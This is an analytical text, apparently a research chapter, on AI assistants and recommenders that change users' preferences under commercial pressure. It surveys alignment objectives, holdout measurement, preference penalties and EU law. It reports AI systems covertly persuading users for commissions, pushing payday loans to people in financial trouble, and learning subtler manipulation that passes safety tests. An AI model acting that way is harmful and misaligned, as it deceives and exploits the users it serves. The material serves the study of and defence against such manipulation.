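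Using later regret to decide which preferences count arbitrarily favours the later point of view over the earlier one, as the economist Bernheim points out. A lack of regret is also weak evidence when the persuasion may still be affecting the person. In the eBook experiment, most people who had kept their books kept them again after learning about the promotion.

Averaging the two sets of preferences does not solve the problem. With equal weights, Maya's $30 loss and $30 gain cancel out, and with unequal weights, the answer depends on which set counts for more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that treating someone as a series of separate selves, each with a vote, ignores what makes them one person.

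### Changes that both versions accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing. They call a plan unambiguously desirable if the person does at least as well under it as she would without the system, by every set of preferences she could come to have. If *V*_θ(π) is the value of a plan π by the preferences she has in cognitive state θ, and π₀ is the plan of doing nothing, the condition is

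V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π₀) for every θ she could reach.

A system that meets this condition harms no version of the person, but it may still change her preferences if every version approves of the result.

Whether the assistant may sell Maya the frother machine depends on what she would have done without the assistant. The plain machine is worth $40 to her by both sets of preferences, while the frother machine is worth $10 by the earlier set and $70 by the later one. If she would have bought the plain machine, the assistant may not sell her the frother machine, because she would be worse off by the earlier set. If she would have bought nothing, either machine would make her better off by both sets. Neither machine is better than the other by both sets, so the standard permits either sale, and the owner will prefer the one that pays a commission.

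More often the standard is too strict. In Bob's case, the original Bob wants no conspiracy theories and the converted Bob wants them constantly, so the only acceptable plan is to do nothing. The more ways a system could change someone, the more versions of her can reject its plans. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if doing nothing is the only acceptable plan, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

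### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI system when people's preferences may change. They call these objectives "notions of alignment" because each describes what it means for a system to serve a person.

The video service from the previous section shows how the objectives differ. A user rates a round of cookery lessons 6 and a round of product reviews 4. She rates a round of promotional clips −1, but after one round of them she rates reviews 9. The table shows which plan each objective selects over five rounds, assuming that her ratings of lessons and clips never change, that her tastes would stay the same without the service, and that having no service scores 0.

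| Objective | Preferences used to score each round | Best plan for the video service | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Those she has during that round | Persuade her, then show reviews | Often rewards changing people |
| **Final reward** | Those she has at the end | Persuade her and show reviews, in any order | Ignores every objection she had earlier |
| **Initial reward** | Those she had at the start | Lessons | Can trap people in old preferences |
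| **Natural shifts reward** | Those she would have had without the system | Lessons | Cannot help people to improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Lessons | Often leaves nothing to do |
| **Myopic reward** | Current ones, ignoring all later rounds | Lessons | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
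| **Privileged reward** | One set that the designer considers correct | Lessons by her original tastes, reviews by her persuaded ones | Somebody must choose the set |
| **ParetoUD** | Every set she could have, each compared with having no system | Lessons, reviews or a mixture | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD selects plans that are unambiguously desirable and that no other such plan beats by every set of preferences.

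Under final reward, the service could show her four rounds of reviews she dislikes and persuade her only at the end. The total by her final preferences would still be 35, the same as if it had persuaded her first.

Only the first two objectives favour persuasion, so the other six may look better. But in the piano version of the example, which has the same numbers, none of those six would give the dull first lesson. Its benefit comes entirely from a change in how the pupil judges later rounds, and they either do not count that benefit or forbid the change. (If the lesson also taught her a skill, some of them might allow it.)

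Carroll and colleagues find in their examples that each objective either permits influence that people may not want or is so restrictive that it often leaves the system with nothing useful to do. The examples are small and artificial, and the failure of eight objectives does not prove that no better one exists. But Carroll and colleagues assumed that the designer already knows people's preferences and how they change, so a lack of data about preferences does not explain the failures. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the advertiser and the piano teacher alike. To tell them apart, a designer needs other information, such as whether the person understood her options, how the change came about or what she thinks of it.

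### Choices made in suitable conditions

Economists have proposed using only choices made under good conditions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, work directly from choices and do not assume that people have true preferences behind them. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect what someone picks but is not part of what she gets, such as the order of a list. They say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if, roughly, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

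Maya would choose the plain machine if she hadn't had the conversation and the frother machine if she had, so neither is unambiguously her choice. Bernheim later explained how to express such a partial answer in money. If someone will accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the setting, owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. By the same method, the frother machine is worth between $160 and $220 to Maya, and buying it instead of the plain one could leave her anywhere from $30 worse off to $30 better off.

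When a person's choices are consistent, this approach never overrules her and gives the usual answer. However, a persuader can exploit it. Maya's earlier choice still counts, so the assistant cannot make the frother unambiguously better, but after a single successful conversation the frother no longer counts as unambiguously worse.

Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude choices as suspect when the person misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked something, remembered it wrongly or failed to foresee the consequences. Evidence of the misunderstanding can come from psychology, brain research or a simple test of what she knows. In one of their examples, a man picks one option when he hears both described and the other when part of the description is in writing. If he had to read that part in a dark room, the choice he made after hearing both descriptions is the better guide to his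 preferences.

They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in sound situations. For example, American visitors to Britain step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way, although their other choices show that they want to cross the road safely. Bernheim stresses that a misunderstanding alone does not make a choice mistaken. If a woman picks a box of pears thinking it contains bananas, but would have picked it anyway had she known, she made no mistake.

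The rule works well for false beliefs. Most people who pay extra for a branded headache remedy presumably wouldn't if they knew what pharmacists know, so an analyst can set those purchases aside. But Maya understood both machines, so an analyst applying the rule has no reason to exclude her second choice. Bernheim and Rangel mention in passing that analysts might need to exclude situations that "confuse or manipulate" people, but their detailed rule covers only failures to process information.

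They also consider following whatever a person usually chooses and ignoring the exceptions. They object that people may choose best in a rare situation, and that which choice is most frequent depends on how an analyst divides up the situations. The rule would also reward advertisers for repeating an ad until the choice it prompts becomes the usual one.

The framework also leaves open whether advertising is part of the setting or part of the product. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition affects only a person's experience of the product, or also the act of choosing it. A car's colour, for example, is the same whoever chooses the car. If serving cappuccino brings Maya more pleasure after the conversation, she would have that pleasure even if someone else had bought the machine for her. In that case, the conversation changed what she was buying, and her choices do not conflict.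 The same question underlies Dixit and Norman's disagreement with their critics over whether existing buyers had gained $8,000 from an advertisement.

### Informed and ideal preferences

Another approach counts what Maya would prefer under ideal conditions. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton instead asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. The difference matters because a Maya who had tasted every coffee might want equipment that would be wasted on the real Maya.

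Whether the assistant made Maya better off depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Perhaps most people stop using their frothers within a month, and her guests would rather have tea. The assistant made her better off if she would still want the frother after learning this, and worse off if she would prefer the plain machine, even though everything it said was true.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution. Informed preferences suit cases where people are learning about the world or about what they already want. But someone may come to value different things, in which case neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. Suppose Maya knows how often people use frothers and what guests drink, and the conversation has only made her care more about being a good host. There may be no missing fact that would settle which of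 her preferences should count.

The greater difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as being informed. A designer might describe the milk residue that frothers leave behind, or show a film of friends laughing over cappuccino. Both are truthful, but they could lead Maya to choose different machines. Franklin and colleagues observe that even the emphasis on calm reflection is a preference about preferences. Some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A seller could abuse the standard by claiming that anyone who really understood coffee would want a frother. Maya could not refute this by saying what she wants, because the claim is about what a hypothetical, better-informed version of her would want.

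### Preferences about preferences

Maya may have views about what she should want. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or will be, from preferences about how one's preferences form. Maya might wish she cared less about impressing people, which is a meta-preference. She might also object to paid persuaders trying to change her tastes, which is a preference about how her preferences form.

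The conversation wronged her if she has either view, but not if she enjoys picking up new tastes and doesn't care where they come from. This standard can also distinguish the advertiser from the piano teacher. A pupil who signs up for lessons hopes to love playing one day, so the teacher is helping her acquire a preference she already wants to have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such hopes directly, and they suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences as well as events.

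But persuasion can change meta-preferences too. An advertiser who tells people they deserve a treat is trying to change how they feel about wanting one, and the assistant could have told Maya that generous hosts are proud of caring what their guests think. Many people also have no meta-preference about milk frothers until somebody asks them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

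Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice between choices is another choice, made in a particular setting. Suppose someone plans a week ahead to eat fruit but chooses cake on the day. Any earlier decision about which choice should count is also made at a distance, so it cannot show whether distance improves judgement. An analyst could ask her to choose between her decision about the cake and the cake, but that choice would need the same defence. Her answers might also reverse at each new level. The analyst can stop at the second level, but her choices do not justify stopping there.

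### Experienced well-being

Some economists measure well-being directly, by asking people how much pleasure or pain they feel from moment to moment, or how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. An analyst could ask Maya about her mornings over several months and compare her answers with those of similar people who bought the plain machine. The analyst would not need her rankings of the two machines. If the frother sat in a cupboard, her answers might show that she had gained nothing from it, which the sales record would not.

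However, most purchases are too small to have a visible effect on anyone's life satisfaction, so a study would need a great many buyers like Maya. Persuasion can also affect how people report their satisfaction. After hearing how much pleasure a frother brings, Maya may rate the same cup of coffee higher without enjoying it more.

Bernheim doubts that people have an overall level of well-being that a survey could detect. A person can be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite all at once, without having any overall feeling. The person combines these feelings only when asked to, and the weight given to each may depend on the question. If their answers about happiness and life satisfaction differ, an analyst has no objective way to choose between the answers.

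He would still use such reports to predict what people would choose if they understood the consequences. For example, people who misjudge how they will feel about a long commute may choose the wrong place to live, and reports from those who already commute can suggest what they would have chosen had they known. An analyst can use both survey questions, along with physical measures such as heart rate or facial expression, and keep whatever improves the prediction. Bernheim cites experiments in which combining measures greatly reduced the errors that came from taking one at face value. Experienced well-being is then evidence about informed choices, so the analyst must still decide what counts as informed.

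### Preferences that adapt to hardship

People's preferences can be a poor guide to their welfare even when nobody has manipulated them. Some preferences adjust to what is available, and philosophers call these adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrates them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's new preference spares him frustration, but it does not show that he is better off without grapes.

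Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that people living in poverty or under oppression may stop wanting schooling or decent medical care if they have never had a chance of either, and may say that they are content. An analyst who relied on their current preferences, choices or reported satisfaction could conclude that they need little.

Adaptive preferences are a serious problem for counting the preferences people had before they were influenced, because in these cases the original preferences mislead and outside influence might help. Suppose a man has had a painful knee for so long that he no longer thinks of it as something a doctor could treat. A drug company's advertisement makes him want treatment. The company has a financial interest in changing his mind, but he may be much better off than if he had been shielded from the advertisement and stayed resigned to the pain.

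Counting informed preferences works fairly well in this case if he did not know that treatments exist. It works less well if he knew and had stopped caring, since more facts might not revive the want. Changes in circumstances or encouragement from other people might revive it, but could equally give him a want he never had.

Some adapted preferences aren't mistakes. A runner with a damaged knee may take up swimming and come to love it without being deluded. Elster distinguished people who deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances from those whose wants shift without their noticing. The runner and the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, both stop wanting what they can't have, so the distinction depends on how the change happened.

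### What makes influence manipulative

The same idea might apply to Maya. An analyst could ignore which machine she ended up preferring and ask whether the assistant changed her mind by acceptable means. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues organise existing definitions around four features:

- **Incentive:** the influencer gains from the change.
- **Intent:** the influence is part of a plan and not an accident.
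- **Covertness:** the person does not know how someone is trying to influence her.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off.

Definitions of manipulation differ. Daniel Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. Other definitions focus on pressure, trickery or influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Marcia Baron holds that someone can manipulate without intending to, if they are determined to get their way and reckless about how they do it. Cass Sunstein's test, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, is whether the influence engages the person's capacity for reflective choice.

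By most of these definitions, the case against Maya's assistant is strong. Its owner had a conflict of interest, it did not mention the commission, and it influenced her by making her think about dinner parties, not by comparing the machines. The piano teacher also earns money from lessons, but the pupil knows what the teacher is trying to do and came for that. A test of how the influence worked can therefore distinguish the two cases without ranking frothers against pianos, which none of the eight objectives could do.

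Each feature is hard to establish for software, though. Carroll and colleagues treat a system as having intent if its behaviour is best understood as reasoning or planning about how to reach some goal, but researchers do not agree on how to test for this. Researchers could ask users whether they knew a system was influencing them, but the question itself may prompt users to say yes. Users may not understand how a recommender works even when nobody is hiding anything. Disclosure does not guarantee understanding, since the chatbots in the eBook experiment remained persuasive when every promoted book had a label.

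Defining manipulation partly by harm brings back the original problem, because an analyst cannot say whether Maya is worse off without deciding which preferences count. If the analyst compares her with her earlier self and treats any significant change as harm, then even a news service that keeps her informed harms her. Leaving harm out of the definition avoids this, but then some manipulation is beneficial. For example, when a government registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are donors, partly because opting out takes effort. This influence relies on inertia more than on reasons, yet many people welcome the result.

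Checking how a preference was formed therefore cannot fully replace checking whether it serves the person well. An honest enthusiast with nothing to gain might talk Maya into a machine she never uses. Nobody had manipulated the preferences of the man with the painful knee, but they still served him badly. And an assistant that has ruled out every improper method of persuasion still has to decide which of the two machines to recommend.

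The process does affect how much an analyst can learn from Maya's later preferences. If she changed her mind after an adviser with nothing to gain helped her compare the machines, her new preference is some evidence that the frother suits her. It is very little evidence if an assistant working for a commission persuaded her and would have pushed the frother whatever she was like.

### Standards that do not rest on preferences

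Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should make AI systems follow the standards that suit their role, rather than make anyone's preferences the final target. For a general-purpose assistant, that means acting as a good assistant would. They note that developers partly do this already, because the people who compare a chatbot's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would personally like to receive.

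As they describe it, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what someone wants or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating her, and it takes account of other people's interests.

Whichever machine Maya now prefers, her assistant failed by this standard because it used her uncertainty to serve its owner. It should have asked how she makes coffee, compared both machines and disclosed the commission. If she had then wanted the frother, selling it to her would have been fine.

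Carroll and colleagues suggest aiming for help that people find acceptable, even if nobody can define the best possible help, which may be closer to how people already help one another. They take some hope from the fact that a good friend can help someone choose a career without a theory of which future self matters most.

But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to allow only "normatively acceptable" ways of changing someone's values, and the other standards were supposed to settle which ways are acceptable. They would have everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards. In Maya's case that would include the seller, who might argue that customers expect a little salesmanship. Developers who train assistants to meet the agreed standards would also rely on human judges, and a persuasive assistant could influence those judges too. Nor can a system always stay neutral about a hard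 choice, since the office software that orders one kind of coffee for a thousand people has to choose which kind.

Roles can also conflict. People accept that a salesman will praise what he sells, but they would be angry to learn that their accountant took commissions from the funds she recommended. A shopping assistant's user may think it is advising them, as an accountant would, when it is selling for its owner. We can use the ideal of a good assistant to judge Maya's case clearly only if the assistant was supposed to be working for her.

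## How to collect preferences and write objectives when persuasion is present

Suppose a designer has decided that an assistant works for Maya, and wants a seller's commission to have no effect on the assistant's estimate of what Maya wants. The designer can act when the assistant collects preferences, when it estimates them, when she writes its objective, and when her company decides what sponsors may buy. Nearly every method compares Maya's current preferences with a baseline, and the results depend heavily on which baseline the designer picks. She can pick one without deciding which version of Maya's preferences is the true one.

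### Recording what people saw before they answered

Many systems could store a preference as a bare value, such as 8 out of 10 for milk frothers. A more useful record would add when the user gave the rating, what they had just seen, who paid for it and whether the user knew who paid. If a user rated frothers 3 at ten o'clock, talked to the assistant for half an hour and then rated them 8, a developer could look at both ratings and the conversation between them. A system that keeps only the latest value discards that evidence. The extra fields are easy to store, but they cover only what the company can observe, so they would not show that the user had seen a television commercial.

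The assistant should also ask what Maya wants before it mentions any product. It could ask every customer about the same list of features, so that it cannot ask about cappuccino and skip noise. But early answers can be crude. Someone who has never owned an espresso machine may rate noise as unimportant because she doesn't know how loud the pumps are. The system can compare her later answers with her first, but the first may not be the better guide to what she needs.

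The preferences people report also depend on what they know when they answer. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) added an advertisement to 258 chatbot conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two placements at a time, and the position they preferred moved towards the end of the response when the advertisement was labelled "Sponsored". A company could therefore choose a different layout depending on whether its raters knew they were reading an advertisement. The study is only indirect evidence about preferences for products, because people were judging layouts and not buying anything.

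Ai and colleagues tested whether eight leading language models could stand in for customers, which might save developers money. Even the most consistent model changed its answer on about a quarter of the comparisons when the two versions swapped places, and the models' choices of placement differed systematically from people's.

The last question should come after disclosure. In the eBook experiment, readers who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout were about as likely to give up their books after the debriefing as readers who had seen none. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. A useful disclosure would therefore describe what the assistant did. The company might tell Maya that the maker of the frother model pays a commission and that the assistant kept bringing up dinner parties, then show her the plain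 machine again and ask which she wants. Some people will reject a product they like out of annoyance, and the company will lose sales by asking. It could ask only a random sample of customers and still learn how often the answer changes.

### Measuring the shift with a holdout group

Maya's two ratings do not show what she would have come to want without the assistant. A company can estimate this for a group of people by randomly choosing some customers to get no sponsored persuasion. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence by this kind of comparison:

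influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c).

Here P is the probability that a user with preferences *u*, in context *c*, ends up with product *x*. The sponsor's intervention is π, and ∅ means no intervention. The word "do" means that somebody imposed the condition, as in an experiment, rather than observed it.

In the eBook experiment, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book after open persuasion, compared with 22.4% on the search page. Persuasion therefore diverted a net 38.8 readers in every 100 to sponsored books. If it put nobody off sponsored books, 63% of the readers who chose one after persuasion (38.8 / 61.2) would have chosen an unsponsored book on the search page.

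The search page is an imperfect holdout because it also put sponsored books in the top places and wasn't a chatbot. The chat placement group is a closer match, since its chatbot differed from the persuasive one only in describing every book neutrally. In that group, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book. Measured against that rate, the net diversion is 34.4 people in 100, or 56% of those who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot.

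These are net figures. If the chatbot's enthusiasm put off some readers who would have chosen a sponsored book on the search page, it must have won over more than 38.8 in 100 to reach 61.2%. It could have put off at most 22.4 in 100, so it won over between 38.8 and 61.2 in 100. The 63% is therefore a minimum, apart from a sampling error of about 7 points either way.

A recommender could use the estimate to correct its records. If it counts each sponsored choice as 0.37 of a choice and each unsponsored choice as two, the totals match those on the search page. That may be good enough for a list of bestsellers, but it is much less useful for personal recommendations. The experiment does not show which readers wanted the sponsored thriller all along and which ones the chatbot talked into it, so the recommender gives both groups' choices the same weight of 0.37.

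Training only on the holdout group's choices would avoid the need for the weights, but that group is usually small. Detecting small effects also takes large groups, because the number of people needed rises with the inverse square of the effect. The eBook experiment could detect a 10-point difference with about 400 people in each group, but a 1-point difference would take about 40,000 in each. People in a holdout group also still see other companies' advertisements and their friends' purchases, as they did in the nine-year Facebook experiment.

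Unlike a real customer, a simulated one can consider the same offer both with and without a sales pitch. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) used one language model to write messages for a travel agency that earned commissions and another to play the traveller. The traveller considered each trip twice, once with a sales message and once with a plain statement of facts. The sales messages led to about 8 more acceptances per 100 pairs when one model played the traveller, and between 3 and 4 more when another did.

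This method identifies which simulated travellers changed their answers. But Liu used 143 cases in which the traveller was nearly indifferent and a small push could change the decision, so the effect would probably be smaller across all travellers. A fixed formula also capped the value a message could add to a trip at 5% of the traveller's budget. An agency could not impose that cap on real customers, and Liu leaves open whether real travellers would respond as the models did.

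### Penalising changes in preferences

A designer who can estimate the shift can include it in the system's objective. In their 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues write the value of what a user picks at step *t*, judged by preferences *u*, as *r*ₜ(*u*). An ordinary recommender maximises the total of *r*ₜ(*u*ₜ), where *u*ₜ is what the user wants at that moment. To measure how far the system has moved her, they compare this total with the value of the same items judged by preferences they consider safe:

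D = Σ [rₜ(uₜ) − rₜ(uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)].

If the items look good only to the person the system has created, *D* is large. They use two versions of safe preferences. One is the user's initial preferences, *u*₀. The other is *u*ₜʳⁿᵈ, the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. Subtracting a penalty for each and rescaling gives the objective

Σ [rₜ(uₜ) + ν₁rₜ(u₀) + ν₂rₜ(uₜʳⁿᵈ)],

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. The penalised system therefore scores every choice by three versions of the user and adds up the results.

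With equal weights, this worked well on simulated users. The reinforcement-learning recommender's value rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by users' initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. That drop might matter to a company that sells advertising, although the paper calls it slight.

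A real platform can't read users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model of users from only the options they had seen and the choices they had made, then trained recommenders on that model. The learned model greatly overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score on the three measures, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, estimating its score at 15.15 when the true figure was 15.52. The learned model may do worse with real people, whose tastes change in more complicated ways.

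The video service from earlier shows how hard it is to choose the weights. Over five rounds, persuading the user to like reviews scores 35 by her current ratings and 15 by her original ones, while cookery lessons score 30 by both. If original ratings get a weight of ν, persuasion wins only when 35 + 15ν is more than 30 + 30ν, so any weight above one-third prevents it. Over twenty rounds, persuasion scores 170 and 75 while lessons score 120 by both, so the weight must exceed about 1.1 to prevent persuasion. A weight that prevents persuasion in a short test may be too low once the system serves people for longer.

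A large enough bonus from a seller could also outweigh a penalty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits instead. If *d*ₜ is the gap at step *t* between a person's preferences and those she would have had under a baseline policy, the limits are

dₜ ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step, and Σ dₜ ≤ B overall.

Under this limit, a platform cannot shift preferences by more than *B*, however large the reward. It can still use all of *B* for the shifts that bring the highest reward. When preferences cannot be observed directly, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people choose in one fixed situation, such as between the same two espresso machines every time.

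Penalties and limits both depend on a trustworthy baseline. If sellers pay to be in a shop's catalogue, even random recommendations from it show people what the sellers paid to list.

### Shortening the horizon

A designer can also stop rewarding long campaigns by making the system ignore later rounds. The system then picks the action *a* with the highest immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*) in its current situation *s*. This stops the video service from persuading its user but also rules out the dull first piano lesson.

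*MONA* (2025) tries to recover useful actions of that kind by putting foresight into the reward. The system still optimises one step at a time, but an overseer scores each step by how good its long-run effects are likely to be. The overseer must score the step before seeing its outcome, because feedback from the real outcome would again reward the system for multi-step tricks. The overseer could approve the piano lesson and reject the promotional clips, even though the user's ratings follow the same pattern in both. This depends on the overseer's judgement and independence, since an overseer who earns a commission might approve the clips.

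Short horizons also don't prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned some of their harmful behaviour in conversations of a single exchange. When they mixed safety examples into the training, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model did better on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, though in some cases the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

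### Giving no credit for a changed user

Another approach lets the system plan ahead but ignores any reward it gets by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into a robust part *S*, such as prices and delivery times, and a delicate part *Z*, such as the user's preferences. A part is delicate if designers cannot easily say what they want for it and deliberate influence over it can easily do harm. An action can earn reward along two paths:

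action → *S* → reward

action → *Z* → reward

Ordinary training counts both, so the system has an incentive to control *Z*. Farquhar and colleagues cut the second path. They also cut any arrow from *S* to *Z*, because the system could otherwise change preferences indirectly. If *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ) is the total reward from action *a* with the preferences it would produce, they maximise

U(a, Z_ā)

instead, where *Z*_ā is how preferences would have developed after some default action *ā*. The system gets credit for serving those preferences well, and none for replacing them.

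They illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot would have to push him into the river to get past. An ordinary learner pushes him, while a path-specific learner takes the long way. It calculates its reward as if he were still blocking the path after being pushed, so pushing him gains it nothing.

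For the video service, the objective counts a round of reviews as 4 even after the clips have raised the user's rating to 9. The table compares the objectives over five rounds, assuming her tastes would not have changed without the service.

| Objective | Lessons | Persuade, then reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Current ratings only** | 30 | 35 |
| **Penalised, with equal weights on three sets of ratings** | 90 | 65 |
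| **First round only** | 6 | −1 |
| **Path-specific, with ratings held at their present values** | 30 | 15 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive to change preferences is enough only if preferences are stable, meaning that a system without that incentive is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say this stability is hard to prove.

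The method is also hard to apply. Over more than one step, a company cannot measure a path-specific effect by experiment alone, because the calculation combines the results of one action with the preferences that would have followed a different action. The company also needs a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

Path-specific objectives have a more basic gap for advertising, because they don't correct for persuasion that happens outside the system. If the man in the robot's way falls into the river by himself, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, if a seller's commercials have already raised the user's rating of reviews to 9, the recommender treats that as her present state and shows her reviews. A company could therefore run a path-specific recommender and still persuade users through its advertising department.

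### Separating advice from sponsorship

Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims altogether. Their results offer some support for this, since the chatbot that described every book neutrally swayed few people.

Qiu and Mei report how the main AI companies described their own advertising policies in public documents as of May 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft both said they put advertisements below the chatbot's answer, and Microsoft said it added a sentence explaining how each one related to the conversation. Google said it could place them above, below or, in some countries, inside its AI Overviews. Perplexity said sellers could not pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic said its chatbot Claude would carry no advertising.

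Advertising and a chatbot can still affect each other when advertisements are kept out of the chatbot's answers. Meta said that it might use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements on its other platforms. A company could also place advertisements below the answer but train the chatbot to increase total revenue, in which case the chatbot might learn to raise topics that attract expensive advertisements. Qiu and Mei describe two other influences that banning sponsors from the answer would not stop: a platform may favour its own products without payment, and sellers can word their web pages to influence the chatbot without the platform's help.

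Some researchers would auction influence over the chatbot's answer itself. Qiu and Mei survey designs in which advertisers bid for single words, for passages or for a say in which reply the chatbot gives. They found no public record of a company running such an auction openly. OpenAI uses a more conventional auction for the space below the answer. It weights each bid by how relevant the advertisement is to the conversation, and the winner pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up.

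Requiring ads to be relevant protects users only weakly, because an overpriced flight to Mumbai is still relevant to someone going there. A designer could instead let a product win the auction only if its value to the user minus its price is at least as high as for the best unsponsored alternative. The sponsored flights that cost about $750 more than similar ones would then be ineligible, however much the sellers bid. If two espresso machines were each worth $40 more to the user than their price, the sellers could bid for first place and she would lose nothing.

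However, somebody has to estimate the value, and the result depends on which preferences they use. The frother machine passes the test if they use Maya's preferences after her conversation with the assistant, but fails if they use her earlier ones. The limit therefore works best with earlier preferences, or with facts such as price that persuasion cannot change. The limit would also cost the platform money, because sellers will pay less if they cannot win customers whom a rival would serve better.

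### Asking for a neutral table

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by changing what they ask for. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight-booking experiment with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. They then added a short request to the customer's message for the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across 1,000 trials with the ten open models, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. With the OpenAI models, they fell from 53% to zero in 200 trials.

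The table itself may deserve little of the credit. Maier and colleagues also tested other requests:

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% |

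Telling the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight accounted for nearly all of the effect, and nobody tested a table without that rule. The rule suits a choice between two similar flights, but it would suit books or espresso machines less well, because the cheapest is often not the one the customer would like best. A table might help more with those choices, for example by listing the noise levels of all the machines side by side, but the experiment cannot show this.

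The customer's request for a table also worked better than the company's own instructions. GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26% when the website told it to consider only the customer's interests, and to zero when the customer asked for a table. But the website had only asked the models to favour its sponsors. A company that wanted to sell persuasion could tell its assistant to refuse such requests or to leave cheaper flights out of the table. Most customers also will not know to ask for a table, though a regulator or a well-meaning company could make it the default.

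Maier and colleagues do not think the method would protect people from harmful products. The ten open models in their study promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble in 95.8% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in every trial. Someone who needs rent money tonight would struggle to compare offers, and a table of payday lenders would still leave out the option of not borrowing. Maier and colleagues see training the models to refuse as the only remedy for this problem.

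### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation of this kind.

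The eBook chatbots changed many decisions, but nobody suffers significant harm from buying a well-reviewed $7 book. A $750 overpayment for a flight comes closer to significant harm. Promoting payday loans to people who cannot pay their rent is the strongest case. It might also fall under a second ban, on exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that it protected behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later, when nobody would connect the two. They proposed banning systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. The final Act still refers only to behaviour. Their proposal would close this gap, but courts would then have to decide which of Maya's preferences is distorted,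 and philosophers and economists have not agreed on how to do that.

Proving a breach is also difficult under the present wording. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that distort people's decisions, but Liu points out that it specifies no test for distortion, and that American and Chinese rules have the same weakness. A holdout group could supply part of a test, because it shows how many people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the eBook experiment, it would not show whether any particular reader was one of them, but a court that asks only what is more likely than not might accept a figure of 56% or 63%.

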